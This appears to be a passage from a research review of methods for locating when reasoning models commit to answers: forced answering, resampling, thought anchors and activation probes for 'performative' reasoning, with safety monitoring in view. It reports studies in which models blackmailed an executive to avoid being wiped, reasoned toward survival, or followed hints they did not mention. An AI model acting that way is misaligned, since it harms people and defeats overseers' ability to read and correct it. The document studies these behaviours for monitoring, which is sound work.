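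Copying affects the boundary as well as the corruption test. Confidence in "49" will jump after the sentence in which the model first writes 49. In mathematics, the model may well work out the answer at that moment, but the same jump would appear if it had decided earlier and only then wrote the answer down. A model's internal commitment can differ from the answer it states. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, estimated commitment from the internals of nine models and found that it aligned with the stated answer at 61.9% of steps.

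### Finding the boundary in one pass

Scalena and colleagues trained an attention probe to sort sentences into the three stages, so that they could find the boundary while the model is still writing. The probe takes the activations at the last token of each sentence so far. It combines those from recent sentences using attention weights and adds the current sentence's separately. The researchers flag the boundary when the probe labels two sentences in a row as a final guess.

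They trained the probes on MATH-500 and tried different layers and lengths of recent text. These are the results for the best version for each model on MATH-500 test problems:

| Model | Boundary detected | Alarm too early | No alarm | Reasoning tokens saved by stopping at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 93% | 7% | 0% | 35% |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 95% | 5% | 0% | 66% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95% | 5% | 0% | 66% |

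An alarm counts as a detection if it comes at the boundary sentence or up to two sentences after it. Exact hits, which must fall on the boundary sentence itself, are much less common. In one reported result, 92% of traces had a detection but only 27% had an exact hit, so in 65% of traces the alarm came one or two sentences late.

Some delay is expected because most of the recent text the probe reads at the boundary still comes from before the answer settled. The evidence becomes clearer with each sentence after that. The two-label rule adds another sentence of delay. A delay of one or two sentences in a long trace is usually tolerable for monitoring. But a 27% hit rate means the probe picks the wrong sentence in almost three out of four traces, which is a problem for a researcher who wants to know which sentence determined the outcome.

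The table may also overstate how well detection worked. The detected, early and missed shares add up to 100% for each model, so no alarms are reported as more than two steps late. Either there were none or the paper counts them as detections. The median error in a related test was one sentence, which suggests that most alarms were prompt, but a median is little evidence about the slowest ones.

The rate of early alarms also depends on the choice of probe. For Qwen3-14B, the selected probe used the most recent 64 tokens and gave early alarms on 5% of traces. At the same layer, the rate was 16% with 32 tokens and 20% with 128. There is no obvious reason for both shorter and longer windows to do so much worse, and the test set has at most about 50 questions, so part of the selected probe's advantage is probably luck. On the other benchmarks, the rate for this model reached 21%.

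Stopping a model at an early alarm reduces its accuracy. Scalena and colleagues cut traces from gpt-oss-20b at the probe's alarm and made the model answer. On MATH-500, stopping at the first "final guess" label kept 89% of the accuracy of full reasoning and used 39% fewer tokens. Waiting for five such labels in a row kept 98% and used 26% fewer. On ZebraLogic, accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, with only 6% fewer tokens. The probe still did better than cutting every trace at a fixed percentage, so it detects real differences between traces.

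### Which traces count, and which change counts

Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one. This makes sense for studying how reasoning produces an answer, but it excludes cases where the model had its answer before the first sentence. It also guarantees that confidence rises somewhere, which makes finding a boundary more likely.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used forced answering without this filter on several models, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B. Depending on the model, the forced answer never changed in 50 to 68% of multiple-choice traces and 8 to 31% of traces with numeric answers. Scalena's positions therefore describe problems where reasoning made a difference. An average over all problems would put the decision earlier, especially on multiple-choice questions.

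Another choice pushes the result in the opposite direction. The largest rise in confidence need not be the last change of answer. Datta and colleagues date the decision from the last change:

last change = the largest *i* for which the forced answers after *i* and *i* + 1 sentences differ.

On numeric problems, with gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort, only about 25% of the tokens came after this point. For the same model, 32 to 57% of the trace came after Scalena's boundary. The comparison is rough because the problem sets differ, but the definitions predict a difference in this direction. Forced answers in these traces changed 13.8 times on average, or 2.7 times after Datta and colleagues smoothed out changes that lasted only a few sentences. A trace like that can have its one dominant rise in confidence some way before its answer becomes stable.

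Forcing the model to answer causes some of the changes, because early forced answers are often the placeholders that Mo and colleagues found. A strict rule based on the last change counts each of them as a new decision. The largest-rise rule is less sensitive to these changes, but it can miss a real reversal later in the trace.

### Evidence from removing the tail

The most useful check is whether models need the text after the boundary. *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) tested this on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B by forcing an answer every 2,048 tokens. It counted the answer as fixed from the first point after which every forced answer matched the final one. Between 54 and 64% of the thinking tokens came after that point, depending on the problem set. Checks this far apart can miss brief changes in the answer, but the rule is otherwise stricter than looking for the largest rise.

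Lorup then trained the model for two rounds, mainly on its own shortest correct solutions. On 8,983 new problems, the trained model used about a third fewer tokens, and its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original's. Of the thinking tokens it saved, 86% came from the part after the answer was fixed, while the part before shrank by only 12%. Training selected for short, correct solutions and never used the forced answers, so this is good evidence that the model could mostly do without the text that the forced answers had picked out.

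The trained model did worse on the hardest problems. When both models could think for up to 80,000 tokens, it solved 25 fewer out of 1,276, and 15 of those were in competition mathematics. Stopping at the right point was also much harder while the model was still reasoning than finding that point afterwards. With hindsight, cutting each of the original model's traces where its answer became fixed would preserve every answer while using only 35 to 44% of the tokens. Stopping as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points.

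A narrower version of Scalena and colleagues' main finding holds up. On problems where reasoning corrects the answer, forced answering often shows a large jump well before the end of the trace, and the text up to that point is usually enough to reproduce the answer. The contrast between Gemma and gpt-oss-20b also holds, since the same definition and filter apply to both. The evidence that everything after the jump is idle is weaker. Scalena and colleagues caution that later text could still adjust the model's confidence or support the next turn of a conversation, and a forced answer measures neither effect.

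It is also unclear how far the boundary applies to the decisions a safety monitor watches for. Every question in the four benchmarks has a single short answer. An agent makes many choices during a long task, and Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that a boundary may take a different form there or not exist.

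## Continuing the reasoning many times from the same point

Resampling lets a model finish its reasoning many times from the same prefix and counts the final answers, whereas forced answering interrupts the model before it has finished. If 60 of 100 continuations end in A, 30 in B and 10 in C, the outcome distribution at that prefix is 60%, 30% and 10%. Repeating the resampling at later prefixes shows where in the trace the distribution changes.

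### Single tokens that redirect an answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this for individual tokens in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from before reasoning models. They began with one response per question, which the model wrote by always choosing the most probable token. At every position they listed each token that had at least a 5% chance of coming next, and generated 30 continuations from each. A second language model extracted the final answers. Apart from an extra weight for more probable continuations, the outcome distribution at position *t* is

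share of answer *a* = sum over tokens *w* of (probability of *w* at *t*) × (share of continuations after *w* that end in *a*).

A forking token is one where choosing another likely token instead would lead to very different outcomes. One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Continuations from points up to the 34th token most often gave the correct answer, Robin Tunney. The model then wrote "Mia", and almost every continuation from there ended in Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. At the first token, the chance of the model ending with that answer was only about 40%.

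Some forks occur at tokens with no obvious meaning. In a word problem about electricity use, the most common answer was $504 if the next token was "by" and $3,528 if it was an opening parenthesis.

Bigelow and colleagues also ran a statistical test for abrupt changes, or forks, on about 30 responses per task. The test found at least one fork in 63% of responses on a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% on MMLU, 27% on school mathematics problems and none on a coin-flip task.

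### Which sentences matter in a reasoning trace

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied sentences instead of tokens, and used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, instead of GPT-3.5. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The researchers drew 100 continuations at each sentence and analysed only the sentences before the point where more than 98% of continuations reached the same answer.

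Their main measure, counterfactual importance, compares two sets of continuations. In one, the model continues after the original sentence. In the other, it continues from just before that sentence and writes a replacement. Many replacements only paraphrase the original, so they can't be used to test what would happen without it, and the researchers filter them out. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists measures how close the sentences are in meaning. The researchers keep only replacements whose similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median in the data.

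If *p*(*a*) is the share of continuations that end in answer *a* after the original sentence, and *q*(*a*) the share after a replacement with a different meaning, then

importance = sum over answers *a* of *q*(*a*) × ln(*q*(*a*) / *p*(*a*)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

An invented example shows how much the filter matters. After the original sentence, 80% of continuations end in the answer 19 and 20% in the answer 20. Of 100 replacement sentences, 70 are paraphrases and give the same split. The other 30 differ in meaning, and only 40% of the continuations after them reach 19. The filter keeps only these 30, which gives an importance of 0.38. Including the paraphrases raises the share that reach 19 after a replacement to 68% and lowers the importance to 0.04.

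Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or revisit earlier work had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that calculate. Bogdan and colleagues call the most influential sentences "thought anchors". But when they measured importance on the same traces using forced answers, sentences that calculate scored highest.

The two rankings differ because a plan can make the right answer very likely well before forced answers reflect it. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits at four bits each make 20 bits, which overlooks a leading zero. At sentence 13 it set out to convert the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forced answers did not show the importance of sentence 13, because the model finished the conversion only at sentence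 33 and worked out the answer between sentences 34 and 41.

Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in a second distilled model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They caution that the measure is noisy when a sentence has fewer than about ten replacements with a different meaning. Calculations are most affected because the model tends to write the same calculation again. But calculations still ranked lower, even though a divergence estimated from few samples is usually too high, which should make them look more important than they are.

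The ranking is less certain to hold outside mathematics. In a five-day training project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the method to 18 invented criminal cases on which a model's verdict varied. The most influential sentences mostly recalled facts of the case. Both results are plausible, because a verdict depends on which evidence the model brings up, while the answer to a mathematics problem often depends on the choice of method.

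### Ideas that return after deletion

Replacing a sentence doesn't always remove its idea, because the model may write the same thing a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure this with a score they call resilience. They resample from the sentence, look for the closest match to it in the new text, resample again from that match, and count the rounds until no close match appears. They then recalculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never comes back.

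Macar and colleagues tried this on a scenario in which an AI system reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. They used 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. With the original measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important. With the corrected one, planning sentences stood out, while statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. These statements were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. By this measure, such a statement is the wrong place to locate the decision, though a reader would probably pick it. They add that a concern for survival could still be present in the activations when the text doesn't mention it.

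A sentence can also be strongly associated with an outcome without causing it. When a model screened résumés, traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time. Resampling showed that the sentence had almost no effect on the decision, because the text before it had already determined the outcome.

The same study casts doubt on experiments that insert handwritten text. The researchers added sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern to the blackmail traces. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or other traces barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. Models seem to ignore or override text that they would not have produced. This may partly explain why the model recovered so often from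 the false error announcements that Zhou and colleagues inserted.

Macar and colleagues also looked for the place where an unmentioned hint takes effect. They found 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its first sentence, its first two sentences, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and drew 100 continuations each time. The share giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the whole trace, so it would be misleading to name any one sentence as the decision point in traces like these. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, so it was less likely to go back and correct itself.

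### What resampling costs

The computation needed is very large. In Bogdan and colleagues' average trace there are 144 starting points with 100 continuations each, and a continuation has on average about half the trace left to write:

144 × 100 × 2,104 ≈ 30 million tokens.

That is about 7,200 times the length of the trace itself. The shorter GPT-3.5 responses took about a million tokens each, or roughly $2.

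Drawing fewer continuations makes the results noisier. If the true share is *p* and there are *S* continuations, the typical error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*S*). For a true share of 50%, that is 9 percentage points with 30 continuations, 5 with 100 and 1.6 with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) confirmed this relationship using 1.77 billion tokens generated by two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. A curve that had looked jagged with fewer samples became mostly smooth with 1,000 continuations per token, apart from a few abrupt changes, so many of the small turns in low-sample curves are noise.

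The smoothness also reduces the number of continuations needed at each position. If the outcome distribution hardly changes over ten tokens, pooling 30 continuations from each position estimates it almost as well as running 300 from one. Bigelow and colleagues first run change-point detection, which divides the trace wherever the counts shift abruptly. They then pool counts from neighbouring positions only within each segment, giving nearer positions more weight. To choose the settings, they hold back some continuations and check how well the rest predict them.

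They judge the result by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

distance = ½ × (sum over answers *a* of |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|).

For example, 60–30–10 and 50–30–20 are 0.10 apart. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with measurements at every token, smoothing made 5 continuations per token as accurate as about 110 without it, and 30 as accurate as about 220. For the reasoning model, with measurements at every sentence, smoothing was equivalent to running 4.9 times as many continuations at 5 per sentence, 3.1 times as many at 30 and 1.1 times as many at 100. If the 3.1-fold gain held for Bogdan and colleagues' longer traces, about 10 million tokens with smoothing would be as accurate as 30 million without it.

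Most of the saving comes from stretches where the distribution barely changes, which matter least for locating a decision. At the largest forks, where the distribution moved by more than 0.20, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Testing fewer positions also saves tokens but can miss a fork. With 30 continuations per position, the error around forks more than doubled when the spacing between positions increased from 4 tokens to 16. A sensible compromise would be to smooth estimates from a few continuations per position across the whole trace, then run many more continuations around the places where those estimates suggest a change.

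### Right when left to finish, wrong when stopped

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, used both resampling and forced answering on the same prefixes. In their main experiment, they gave Qwen3-32B 500 problems from MATH-500 in its thinking mode and cut the traces at every tenth of their length. From each prefix they drew eight free continuations and one forced answer, which used the same wording and answer box as Scalena and colleagues. They counted a problem as recoverable if at least six of the eight continuations were correct.

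After 10% of the trace, 70% of problems were recoverable, but only 34% of forced answers were correct. Free continuations solved 208 problems that forced answering did not, which is 42% of all 500 problems and about 59% of the recoverable ones. The gap was wider for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 92% for free continuations and 22% for forced answers.

Wang and Zhu work through two problems on which all eight continuations from the 10% prefix were correct:

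| Problem | Correct answer | Forced answer at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100 | −50 | 50 |
| √(f(f(f(f(1))))), where f(*x*) = 2^*x* | 256 | 4 |

The sum consists of fifty pairs, each worth −1, so the forced answer has the right size but the wrong sign. In the other problem, applying f four times gives 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the square root of 65,536 is 256. The forced answer, 4, is the value after two of the four applications. Wang and Zhu describe it as f(1), but f(1) is 2. The calculation looks unfinished, and a model can complete it if it is allowed to keep writing.

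The sum is harder to explain this way, because the forced answer was still 50 after 80% of the trace, and a model should have finished such a short calculation by then. The request for an immediate answer may itself have caused the error.

Of the 208 failures in the larger set, Wang and Zhu classify 30% as recognisable intermediate results and 11% as errors of sign or counting. The remaining 59% were outputs of one or two characters, which could be partial results or placeholders. On 100 of the problems, they tested five ways of asking for the answer. Forced answers were correct between 5% and 41% of the time, depending on the wording, while free continuations were correct 80% of the time.

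Koh and colleagues found that models sometimes keep reasoning when they are supposed to answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* excludes such responses, so that an answer counts as available at a prefix only if the model gives it immediately.

### What eight continuations can establish

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the true share. Wang and Zhu state that the estimate falls within 0.25 of it at least 91% of the time, and cite Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray. For *N* samples and an error of ε, it says that

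probability of an error of ε or more ≤ 2 × e^(−2*N*ε²).

With *N* = 8 and ε = 0.25, the right-hand side is 2 × e^(−1), or about 0.74, so the inequality guarantees only about a 26% chance that the estimate is within 0.25 of the true value. Guaranteeing a 91% chance would take 25 continuations.

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold in the worst case, so the real error is usually smaller. When the true share is exactly 0.5, an estimate within 0.25 of it requires two to six correct continuations out of eight. The binomial distribution gives this a probability of 238/256, or 93%. That is close to the stated 91%, but it depends on the true share. If the share is slightly above 0.5, two correct continuations is just outside the range, and the probability drops to about 82%. The same happens with six correct continuations if the share is slightly below 0.5.

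A more serious problem arises when researchers date a decision by the earliest prefix that passes a threshold. Suppose each continuation has a 50% chance of being correct at every prefix, so no decision is ever made. A prefix will still pass, with at least six of eight continuations correct, 14% of the time. Over nine independent checks, the probability that at least one passes is about 75%. Luck can therefore make an undecided trace look decided, though it can't account for the 70% of problems that were recoverable at the first check, many of them with all eight continuations correct. Requiring two successive prefixes to pass, or drawing more continuations at the prefix that passed, would make these errors less common.

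### An answer can be predictable before the model has computed it

Wang and Zhu conclude that models know an answer before they can say it. They support this with a bound on the total variation distance between the answers a model gives when it continues freely and those it gives when forced:

share correct when free − share correct when forced ≤ distance between the two answer distributions.

The proof uses the definition of total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of answers. The correct answer is one such set, so the difference on it can't exceed the total variation distance. From the measured gaps, Wang and Zhu calculate that the distance for Qwen3-32B is at least 0.54 after 10% of the trace and at least 0.05 after 70%.

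The bound is correct, but it doesn't show why the answers differ. It holds whether the model already has the answer and the forcing words suppress it, or the model has no answer yet and works one out during the free continuation.

If a model always gets 37 × 43 right when it can write out the working, every continuation will end in 1,591, even from an empty prefix. Resampling would then make the outcome look settled before the first sentence. But the model may not have computed 1,591 at that point, either in its text or in its activations. The answer is predictable because the model reliably does the remaining work correctly, so getting the same answer from every continuation doesn't by itself show that the model has already decided.

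Wang and Zhu's measurements fit this explanation well. In a subset of 100 problems, free continuations from the 10% prefix averaged 2,276 tokens, while the original traces had 2,163 tokens left. A model that already had the answer could have stopped much sooner, although models often write more than they need. On the problems the model could solve, eight attempts with no prefix reached 87.6% accuracy by majority vote, and continuations from the 10% prefix were correct 89.0% of the time. This comparison may understate what the prefix adds, because a majority vote usually beats a single attempt, but the model could clearly reach most of that accuracy without the prefix.

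Wang and Zhu also replaced 30% of the tokens in the 10% prefix with random ones, which lowered the share of correct continuations by only 2.8 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded in the prefix. It is at least as likely that the model hardly needed the prefix and solved the problem again from the question.

A more general reason to distrust averages here is that cutting randomly drawn traces after sentence 20 and letting the model continue each one is equivalent to drawing whole traces. The average share of correct endings therefore equals the model's ordinary accuracy, whichever sentence the cut follows. The match is only approximate when traces are cut at a percentage of their length or when only certain problems are kept. A high average 10% of the way through then mostly reflects that the model is good at the problems.

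A decision appears in the spread between traces, not in the average. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. Before the model has settled on an answer in any trace, every prefix might lead to the right answer in 60% of continuations. Once it has settled on an answer in every trace, that share is close to 100% for 60% of traces and close to 0% for the rest. The average is 60% in both cases.

This also casts doubt on another of Wang and Zhu's findings. The average share of correct continuations for Qwen3-32B fell from 81% at the midpoint of the trace to 67.5% at the nine-tenths mark, which they attribute to later text disturbing a correct answer. But 82% of the original traces ended correctly, and an average taken so close to the end should be near that figure. A length limit on continuations might explain the drop. At least one of their experiments capped continuations at twice the length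 of the remaining trace, which leaves little room near the end.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows that limits on the length of continuations can strongly affect where success appears to begin. Bulut cut traces from two small models at increasing lengths and gave each continuation 1,024 tokens. Some problems seemed to have a breakthrough partway through, after which most continuations succeeded. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, some of the same problems could be solved from a 16-token prefix, so the apparent breakthrough was the point at which the remaining reasoning began to fit within 1,024 tokens.

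Bulut therefore compared each prefix with a fresh start that had the same total number of tokens:

advantage = share correct from a prefix of *t* tokens plus *B* more − share correct from scratch with *t* + *B* tokens.

Only one of 178 combinations of problem and model had a prefix with an advantage of at least 50 percentage points on a problem that a fresh start of 4,096 tokens didn't solve. Such a breakthrough could have appeared in only 51 of them, because 84 never reached reliable success and 43 reached it within the first 16 tokens. Earlier reasoning was still useful, mostly because it saved work that the model could have redone. In nine cases where Bulut could match the token totals exactly for a long prefix, continuing beat starting again every time, with a median advantage of 31 points.

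Comparing continuations from a prefix with fresh attempts shows how much the reasoning in the prefix changed the likely outcome. If 96% of continuations edit the test, the prefix made that edit much more likely if only half of fresh attempts make it, but barely more likely if 95% do. Bogdan and colleagues' choice of problems with mixed results served the same purpose, and the logic also applies to actions, including the deceptive ones that Merrill and Srivastava studied.

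Even a large rise may mark where the model chooses a method, before it has an answer. In the base-16 problem, resampling identifies sentence 13, well before the model worked out the 19. A commitment boundary based on forced answers would probably fall later, once the conversion had produced a number. The earlier point is more useful for a monitor that only has to predict what a model will do, even if the model has not computed anything yet. Showing that the model already represented the outcome at that point would require measuring its activations.

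## Reading the answer from activations in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

In March 2026, Boppana and colleagues, most of whom work at Goodfire, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from each prefix of its chain of thought. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (GPT-OSS). An attention probe predicted the answer from the model's activations, forced answering made the model answer immediately, and Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to. The researchers scored all three against the answer the model eventually gave, whether or not it was correct.

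The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. The test sets contained 528 MMLU-Redux questions and 157 GPQA-Diamond questions, each with four options. The researchers treated each paragraph of a trace as one step.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a probe or a forced answer already identifies the model's choice but the text still reads as if the question were open. They add that they don't mean to accuse models of deception.

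They credit the term to Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), who used it for a different mismatch in *Performative Thinking?*. Palod and colleagues trained a small model to write out the steps of a search algorithm before solving a maze. Given 100 grids with no walls, the model found a valid path in only five and sometimes kept writing up to its limit of 32,000 tokens. The length of its traces correlated with the difficulty of the maze only when the maze resembled the training examples.

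The comparison is slightly unfair to the text monitor. Gemini was instructed to ignore analysis that doesn't favour an option and to answer "N/A" rather than guess early, whereas the probe always has to pick a letter. This difference accounts for some of the probe's early lead.

### How the attention probe works

The design comes from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, who needed a strong baseline for testing another kind of probe. It gives each token a weight, and each answer a score:

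weight(*t*) = exp(*q* · *h*(*t*)) ÷ sum over all tokens *s* in the prefix of exp(*q* · *h*(*s*))

score(*a*) = sum over all tokens *t* in the prefix of weight(*t*) × (*v*(*a*) · *h*(*t*)).

Here *h*(*t*) is the list of activations at token *t* in one layer. Training sets the numbers in *q* and *v*(*a*). The probe uses *q* to determine how much weight to give each token, and *v*(*a*) to measure the evidence for answer *a*. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A last step converts the four scores into probabilities.

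Suppose a prefix has three tokens, with *q* · *h* values of 0, 3 and 0 and evidence for answer B of −1, 4 and 0.5. The weights are then about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05, so B's score is 3.6. A plain average would give 1.2, and reading only the last token would give 0.5.

Boppana and colleagues trained one such probe per layer on traces cut off at random points. A probe trained only on complete traces could learn to rely on the closing lines, where the model states its answer. Random cuts train it to use whatever evidence exists earlier.

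R1's best attention probe predicted the final answer with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the MMLU traces. The single-token probes reached only 31.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Boppana and colleagues attribute this to the model updating its answer only at particular tokens. The low accuracy applies to a single probe used at every position. A probe built for one fixed position, such as the last token before the reasoning starts, has an easier task because the information may be there every time.

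They also trained an attention probe on random labels, which scored 28.2%, and concluded that the real probe reads out the answer instead of working it out. This control is weak evidence, because nothing could predict random labels on unseen questions, however much computation it did. The real probe's simplicity is better evidence. It can only average activations and compare the result with four directions, so it is unlikely to be solving science problems itself.

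The accuracy figures are slightly inflated because they come from the layer that did best on the test questions. The choice of layer probably matters little for R1, since the answer was readable in layers 20 to 60. The researchers also used the MMLU probes on GPQA-Diamond without retraining, which is a larger concern. Accuracy there was 67.8% for R1 and only 50.7% for gpt-oss-120b, and further training on 19 GPQA questions barely changed either figure. If the probe finds no answer early in a GPQA trace, the model may not have settled on one, or the probe may have transferred badly. Forced answering is a useful check because it needs no training.

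### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering both identified the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved at similar rates, at least for R1.

To quantify this contrast, Boppana and colleagues averaged each method's accuracy over all questions at each relative position in the trace. They fitted a quadratic curve to smooth noise, measured its slope in each 5% of the trace, and averaged the difference between the probe's slope and the monitor's. They did the same for forced answering.

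| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If positions run from 0 to 1, the average slope of a curve equals its total rise. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises from 75% to 95% over the trace and the monitor's rises from 30% to 92%, their average slopes are 0.20 and 0.62, a gap of 0.42. On that scale, R1's gap of 0.417 on MMLU means that the monitor's accuracy rose roughly 42 percentage points more than the probe's between the beginning and the end of the trace.

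The gap in slopes measures how much the monitor catches up, not how far behind it is. If the monitor stayed 40 points behind until the last step, the gap would be zero, even though the text never revealed the answer. So R1's gap of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond doesn't show that the text contained everything the probe could read. The probe and forced answering were still ahead of the monitor on those questions, although by much less than on MMLU.

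Some of R1's answers to hard questions also appeared early. At the start of its GPQA-Diamond traces, at least one of the probe and the forced answer already matched the final answer about 60% of the time, compared with 44% for two independent random guesses. The smooth rise in average accuracy may also hide sudden changes in individual traces, because jumps at different points average out to a gradual rise.

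The contrast is weaker for gpt-oss-120b, whose gap on GPQA-Diamond is still about half the size of its gap on MMLU. Scalena and colleagues' claim that the model family matters more than difficulty may therefore still be partly right. Forced answering gives a similar ratio, so the poor transfer of the probe is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

It is also uncertain whether difficulty explains the difference between the two benchmarks. MMLU questions are easier, but also more likely to concern facts that appeared often in the training data. Palod and colleagues' maze results suggest that familiarity can matter more than the amount of computation a problem requires. Testing easy but unfamiliar questions would help separate the two explanations.

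### Smaller models

If easy questions produce performative reasoning, a smaller model should show less of it on the same questions, because it finds them harder. Boppana and colleagues tested this on MMLU with four distilled versions of R1, which are smaller models trained to imitate its output. Average probe accuracy rose with size:

| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | 671 billion |
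|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 55.4% | 64.5% | 71.8% | 73.4% | 88.0% |

At every model size, at least one probe could identify the answer near the end of the trace, so the sizes differ mainly earlier. The smaller models also had a narrower gap between probe and monitor, particularly in the first half. Both results fit the prediction and agree with Lanham and colleagues' finding that reasoning more often changed the answers of a smaller model. R1's gap started wide but closed faster than those of the distilled models.

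The evidence for a steady trend with model size is moderate. At 14 billion parameters, the probes failed in most layers, and the researchers suspect a problem with how the probes were trained. Forced answering became less accurate in the second half of the traces at 14 and 32 billion parameters, though an answer should get easier to extract as the reasoning nears its end. The largest model was also trained differently from the others, so size may not be the only cause.

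### One trace that never changes and one that does

The earlier history example asked what the term "New World Order" meant. R1 went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in option B stayed above 90% throughout. By the probe's measurement, R1 wrote the entire trace after it had decided on an answer.

The other example asks what "print tuple[0]" outputs in Python 3 for a given list of values. In Python 2 this command prints the first value, but in Python 3 "print" needs parentheses, so the line causes an error. The probe at first predicted B, the answer that fits Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 worked through the options. At step 38, R1 began discussing the difference between the two versions, and the probe's prediction shifted sharply from B to C.

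Before step 38, the probe's score gave no sign of this reversal. A live monitor that treated 90% as a settled answer would have reported B. A single reversal doesn't mean the probe was badly calibrated, since a well-calibrated probe is wrong one time in ten at 90% confidence.

### What "wait" and "aha" indicate

In the Python trace, the text and the activations change course at about the same time. To see whether this is typical, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label every step in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They then separated out the 215 of 522 MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout.

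| Remarks per step | Confident throughout | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 |

R1 made such a remark about once every 50 steps when the probe was confident throughout, and once every 22 steps otherwise. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were about once every 19 steps and once every 10. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the remarks reflect real uncertainty.

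The paper's abstract goes further, stating that such remarks occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. The numbers don't support this. R1's overall rate of 0.038 implies that about 28% of its steps, and about 15% of its remarks, came from traces that were confident throughout. In some of the remaining traces, the probe may also have stayed at a moderate level with no large shift.

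The labels are another weak point. Gemini had instructions to flag only genuine changes of course, so it may have left out routine uses of "wait" that would have looked performative. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited, Not Invented* that such labels can mislead. On 60 sentences written before and after a model's reinforcement learning, one language-model judge's labels showed revisions falling from 26.0% to 12.9%, while human experts' labels showed them rising from 1.3% to 15.9%. A second judge came close to the experts, so Gemini's labels aren't necessarily wrong, but they need a human check.

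Boppana and colleagues also studied when the models reconsidered relative to shifts in their answers. They defined a shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the top answer's probability between two steps, and searched for reconsiderations within ten steps of it. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as in windows without one, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU, gpt-oss-120b reconsidered after 59% of shifts and in 35% of windows without one. But it also tended to reconsider before shifts, and on GPQA-Diamond it was less likely to reconsider after a shift than in windows without one. Changing the threshold or the window size changed the results substantially, so the researchers found no consistent order between reconsiderations and shifts.

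At 0.096 remarks per step, about 64% of ten-step windows would contain at least one remark by chance if remarks occurred independently, so a real connection lasting one or two steps could easily go undetected.

Other experiments suggest that "wait" has several uses. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability that the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 assigned to the correct answer and located its largest jump. "Wait" appeared both before and after the jump, but the model more often used it to revise its reasoning before the jump and to check it afterwards. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) found features in the activations just before "wait" that make the word more or less likely. Manipulating these features led the model to start again, recall facts, express doubt or double-check.

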